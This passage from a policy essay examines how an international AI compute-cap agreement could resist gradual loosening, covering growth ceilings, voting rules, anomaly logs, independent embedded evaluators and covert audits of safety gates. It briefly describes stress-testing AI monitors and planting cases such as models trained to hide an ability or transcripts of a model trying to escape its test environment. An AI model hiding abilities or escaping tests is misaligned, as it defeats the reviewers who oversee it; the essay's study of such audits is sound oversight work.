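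Karnofsky's advice to set achievable goals is sound for a company that will continue anyway, since an impossible goal wastes effort that could have reduced risk. But it would defeat the purpose of a gate. If governments required only the safeguards that developers could have ready by the next review, developers would pass every time, even when the safeguards a larger model needed did not yet exist.

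## Rules meant to stop the drift, and what they cost

Governments could write protections against drift into the agreement at the start, before companies start complaining about idle data centers. Regulators and treaties in other fields already use versions of several of these protections, with mixed results.

### A ceiling on yearly growth

The simplest protection is a limit on how much the compute cap may rise in a year, which governments could not exceed however well the gates went. They could still choose a larger step size, but they would have to wait longer between steps:

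shortest interval in months = 12 × log(step size) ÷ log(yearly ceiling)

Under a ceiling of 2.5x a year, a threefold step would have to wait about 14.4 months.

| Step size | Shortest interval, ceiling of 2.5x a year | Shortest interval, ceiling of 2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.3 months | 7.0 months |
| 2 | 9.1 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 14.4 months | 19.0 months |
| 5 | 21.1 months | 27.9 months |

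The ceiling of 2.5x a year would rule out tripling the cap every nine months, as the renegotiated terms of an example scheme allowed, bringing it close to race pace. Over five years the cap could grow at most 98-fold, against 3,125-fold at race pace. Anyone could check compliance by comparing published caps, and the rule would limit growth even if the gate caught nothing.

A limit on average growth would still allow a very large single step. After holding the cap still for four years, governments could raise it 39-fold at once (2.5⁴) without exceeding an average of 2.5x a year. The agreement would therefore also need a maximum step size and a rule against making up for time lost to failed gates.

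Governments that set a ceiling can also raise it. The US Congress has raised or suspended the federal debt limit dozens of times, usually after approving the spending that made a higher limit necessary. The naval powers' limit on battleship size held up better, lasting from 1922 until 1938. A compute ceiling would come under similar pressure once developers had built data centers capable of exceeding it.

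Better algorithms would weaken the ceiling even if everyone obeyed it. If they kept tripling the value of each operation every year, effective compute could still grow 7.5-fold a year (2.5 × 3), not far below the ninefold growth that Anthropic treats as normal.

The ceiling would also delay increases that the safety evidence justified. If that evidence supported doubling the cap every six months, a 500-fold rise would take 4.5 years without the ceiling and 6.8 years with a ceiling of 2.5x a year. People who want the benefits of larger models would wait more than two years longer for them, even if the gate had worked perfectly.

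### Votes that favor the lower cap

Under the Montreal Protocol, the old schedule stays in force when the parties can't agree on a new one. A compute agreement could go further and make each increase temporary. For example, the cap would fall back one step after two years unless the parties voted to confirm the increase. Developers would have to justify each increase twice, the second time with two years' experience of the models it had allowed.

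Governments often leave such votes late. According to Finke, the United States and Russia extended New START, their nuclear weapons treaty, in the last month before it was due to expire. If they had missed the deadline, the limits on warheads would have ended. With a temporary increase, a missed deadline would only return the cap to its previous level. But the parties might routinely confirm every increase, because a lower cap would leave idle some data centers that companies had already built.

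The agreement could also require more votes to loosen the cap than to tighten it. Suppose five governments run the scheme and each independently has a 60% chance of wanting a faster pace at any renegotiation. A simple majority would then approve the faster pace 68% of the time. Requiring four votes would reduce the chance to 34%, and requiring all five would reduce it to 8%. Now suppose each government has a 20% chance of wanting to tighten the cap. A majority would do so 6% of the time, but if two votes were enough to tighten it, the chance would be 26%.

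These figures assume that governments decide independently. If the same lobbying or the same fear of an outside rival made all five vote the same way, the chance of a faster pace would be 60% under every rule. Voting rules would also make little difference at the start of the plan by Scher and colleagues, because its council would have two members and a majority would require both.

A government can also use its veto to slow the scheme for reasons unrelated to safety. If its companies had fallen behind, it could block every increase until they caught up, or demand trade concessions in return for its vote. Finke's variant, in which a subset of the signatories could move the agreement to its next phase, would stop a holdout from blocking increases, but it would also remove the protection that the veto provides.

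### A public log of accepted anomalies

If reviewers compare each model only with the last one they passed, a standard can move a long way in small steps. A public log could correct this by recording every anomaly they accept, their reasons, and how far the result was from the original standard.

In the earlier example of a slipping limit, each new model showed 20% more anomalies than the current limit allowed. A log that compared each model with the original limit of 10 per 1,000 tests would show an excess of 20% at the first gate, 60% at the fourth and 134% at the eighth. The agreement could freeze the cap whenever this excess passed 50%, which would happen at the fourth gate here.

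NASA kept a problem log for the shuttle too, but staff could close an entry without solving the problem. A log at a gate would need outside readers, and only new evidence about the danger should justify closing an entry.

AI companies have begun to allow something similar. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because METR published the disagreement, later reviewers can't treat the models as having passed undisputed.

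Companies have reasons to keep much of the evidence secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. A log could likewise give the size of each excess and withhold the technical details. But much of the evidence redacted from METR's report was open to more than one interpretation, and readers couldn't check the one METR chose.

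The log would also depend on what reviewers chose to call an anomaly. They could keep it short by blaming odd results on faulty tests. As models outgrow old tests, reviewers would have to run each replacement on stored copies of earlier models to find which score matches the original limit. Developers might also test less thoroughly if every bad result became public, since anomalies they didn't find wouldn't be logged.

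### Failing cases that reviewers don't know about

Testers can find out what a gate misses by sending it cases that ought to fail, without telling the reviewers. In tests made public in 2015, undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security did this at US airports and got banned items past screeners 67 times out of 70, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. Fortune (2015) reported that one tester set off a metal detector, and the officers who patted him down still missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

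The screeners had caught 4% of the cases. Even allowing for chance in a sample of 70, their true detection rate was probably below 12%. This did not show up in the ordinary record, because so few passengers carry bombs that a checkpoint could miss nearly all of them for years without a disaster.

John Pistole, a former head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), had defended the agency against tests like these by telling Congress that the testers knew its procedures and could hide things better than the best terrorists, according to ABC News. But in a later round, the testers had no special knowledge or training, and the results were consistent at every airport they tried, according to Techdirt's *TSA*. The Washington Times (2015) put the number of airports at eight and quoted the department's inspector general, John Roth, calling the results "disappointing and troubling".

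By then the TSA's acting head had lost his job over the first results, but Roth told Congress that the agency had made no real improvement, according to *Watchdog slams TSA* (Kasperowicz, 2015). An earlier review of checked baggage had found the same thing over a longer period. ABC News reported that the TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training since 2009 without noticeably improving. So the tests exposed a weak gate but did much less to get it repaired. Under a compute agreement, the cap could stay where it was until the gate caught enough of the planted cases.

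Governments would have to decide how many are enough. A gate that catches half of all unsafe models has about a 0.1% chance of catching ten out of ten (0.5¹⁰). Catching all ten would therefore be strong evidence that a gate catches more than half, but doing so is hard even for a good gate.

| Share of unsafe models the gate catches | Chance of catching all 10 | At least 9 of 10 | At least 8 of 10 |
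|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 15% | 38% |
| 90% | 35% | 74% | 93% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

A gate that caught 90% of unsafe models would fail the audit about two times in three if the agreement required it to catch all ten planted cases. If eight were enough, a gate that caught only 70% would pass 38% of the time. More cases would help. At the usual 95% confidence level, catching ten out of ten shows that a gate catches at least 74% of similar cases, and showing that it catches at least 90% would take 29 out of 29.

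Planting an AI model would be harder than planting a fake bomb. Airport screeners see thousands of bags a day, but reviewers who expected one or two frontier models a year would notice ten more. Testers could instead slip falsified results into an ordinary review, such as transcripts of a model trying to break out of its test environment, and correct them before the final decision. They could also submit smaller models trained to hide an ability, which would do less damage if they leaked. Either way, the gate might catch only the kinds of failure that testers had thought of.

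There is already some experience with tests of this sort. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it recently worked with METR on a stress test of the systems that monitor its models, and that the two have provisionally agreed on another. Such tests can measure how much bad behavior a monitor misses. At a gate, the testers would have to work for someone other than the reviewers, as the inspector general's staff did at the airports.

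### Reviewers who lose nothing by refusing

Reviewers would find it easier to refuse a step if refusing didn't put their income or careers at risk. Governments could pay them from a levy on developers that is the same whether models pass or fail. Governments could also appoint reviewers for a single long term and bar them from working for a developer for some years afterward.

No AI assessor works under such terms today. But in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company, and these agreements give some idea of what independent reviewers could see and what a company would try to control.

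Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Six people from METR have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out, however, that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

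OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company announced pilots with four organizations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access doesn't meet that description. Transluce's staff will have six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff members, decides on their requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although these may be the most advanced. But Transluce accepts no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and gives its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

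Apollo Research, another of the four, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI may not demand redactions just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything in more depth.

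In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing." She also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

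Money is a problem for both companies' programs. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. Yet it is working with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. With that much at stake, Accenture would have good reason to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic. One of OpenAI's four assessors is Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and has set a target date of December 15, 2026, for a proposal on how governments could support it.

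Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

A treaty could fix the authority problem, since no company could dismiss the reviewers. The social ties would remain as long as few people understood frontier models well enough to review them and most of those people knew each other. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that assessors with such ties can still report unwelcome findings, although METR agreed with the company on the more important question of how dangerous the models were.

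None of these assessors can stop a training run, which is the larger gap. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programs "may not amount to much" if their findings have little effect on companies' decisions. The findings would have more effect at a gate, and developers would try harder to influence the findings there.

Using the median, or middle, of the assessors' risk estimates at a gate could limit that influence. The AI Futures Project proposes a weighted average, which a single assessor could sway. Suppose the limit is 1%, the weights are equal and four of five assessors estimate the risk at 1.2%. If a company persuades the fifth to say 0.1%, the average falls to 0.98% and the company passes. The median would stay at 1.2%, and the company would have to win over three assessors instead of one.

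### Intervals that lengthen after each step

An agreement could counter the shortening of intervals, the usual fear about drift, by requiring them to get longer. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes this for the release of new models. Each company would wait at least two weeks before its next frontier release, and the minimum wait would then grow by two weeks after every release, up to a ceiling such as 24 weeks. Outsiders could check compliance from public release dates, and companies would spend the extra time on safety testing.

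The first minimum waits, of two and four weeks, would hardly delay anyone, since the post puts the usual gap between frontier releases at four to six weeks. If every company released as soon as the rule allowed, the minimum would reach 24 weeks on the twelfth release, after three years. The post argues that rivals accept gradual limits more readily than sudden ones, and notes that New START gave the two sides seven years to meet its limits. But no one has tried lengthening intervals in AI. Delaying a release also does not delay training, so companies could keep building larger models for their own use.

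The same idea could apply to the compute cap. Suppose the cap doubles at every step, the first interval is 12 months, and each later interval is two months longer than the one before. The ninth interval would last 28 months, and yearly growth would have fallen from 2x to about 1.35x. Nine doublings would take 15 years, instead of nine years with a fixed 12-month interval.

The delay would come when it was most useful. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing the later stages, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. It criticizes fixed compute quotas because most of the extra time they provide comes early. Longer intervals would also leave more time for slow laboratory trials.

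Six more years would also give the agreement more time to collapse. With a 5% chance of collapse each year, it would have a 46% chance of lasting 15 years, compared with 63% for nine. Chips would pile up in the meantime unless governments limited them too.

The post has an escape clause that would let companies shorten the intervals again if an outsider didn't keep to them or if faster progress became safer. The first condition has the same flaw as the escalator clauses in the naval treaties.

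### Why governments might refuse to sign, or leave

Any government that accepts a rule it can't easily change risks the rule turning out badly. That risk is unusually large with AI, because nobody knows how useful or dangerous the next models will be or which country will build them. Strict rules against drift could therefore keep governments from reaching any agreement.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that governments unsure who will gain from a treaty are more willing to sign it if it runs for a limited time and they can then renegotiate it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. On this view, governments may need to accept flexible terms at first to get an agreement that later becomes permanent.

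Finke draws on her work with Allison Nau, which treats the right to withdraw from an agreement as an incentive to join it. She ranks preserving sovereignty second among her criteria for a relaxation condition, after tracking the real risk and before ease of verification. She argues that governments will want a way out because their views of AI will probably change faster than their views on most subjects. They are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

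The treaties in Finke's survey suggest that exit rules alone don't decide whether governments stay.

| Treaty | Notice required to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | Japan left |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Nobody has left, but Russia's president admitted to violations |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation without withdrawing |
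| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | The United States left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | Nobody has left, but no country with nuclear weapons joined |

Japan left the naval treaty despite its long notice period, and no country has used the short notice period in the Biological Weapons Convention to leave. Governments that disliked a treaty could also cheat, suspend it or never join. The nuclear-armed countries stayed out of the 2017 treaty because it would have required them to give up their weapons, and an easier exit would hardly have changed their minds.

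Omitting a withdrawal clause from an agreement also doesn't make exit impossible. Finke notes that the general law of treaties sometimes lets a country withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, and thinks that a country outside the agreement catching up in AI might qualify. Still, Finke would omit the clause if every country able to build frontier AI had signed.

This objection is weakest against the public log and the planted cases, which show governments how well the gate is working but leave them free to vote as they like. Governments would lose some secrecy, since inspectors and outside readers would learn more about each country's models, but a government that fears its rival's models would benefit from learning more about them.

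Governments give up little sovereignty to independent reviewers who only advise, but more if the reviewers' decisions are binding. Finke expects countries to hesitate before joining an agreement that gives an expert council the final decision, because the council might weigh mass unemployment against human extinction differently than they do, or be more or less cautious about both. But ministers can ignore reviewers who only advise, as they do with advice on fishing limits. A compromise would let the reviewers' refusal to approve a step stand unless the parties voted publicly to overrule it and published their reasons.

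A ceiling on growth removes a real choice, but it binds every rival in the same way, and each can see that the others are complying. Following Koremenos's argument, the ceiling could be firm for a limited time. A government that would reject a permanent limit of 2.5x a year might accept one for five years, especially if its chip supply was unlikely to grow much faster anyway. The weakness, which Finke sees in every fixed expiry date, is that everyone who wants a different limit can prepare for the same deadline.

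An agreement to make each wait between compute steps longer than the last would be easy to sign but hard to keep. The governments that signed it would face delays of a few months, while their successors would face waits of more than two years. By then the next models would be worth more, and governments would be more tempted to leave the agreement.

Strict voting rules are the most likely to drive a government out of the agreement, because its main rival could vote year after year to block a step that the government thought was safe. Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, so a country that lost a yearly vote could be free of the cap eight months before the next one, if the others accepted its grounds for withdrawing. A rule that keeps the existing cap during a deadlock is less provocative than one that lowers it automatically, because the losing side keeps everything it already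 had.
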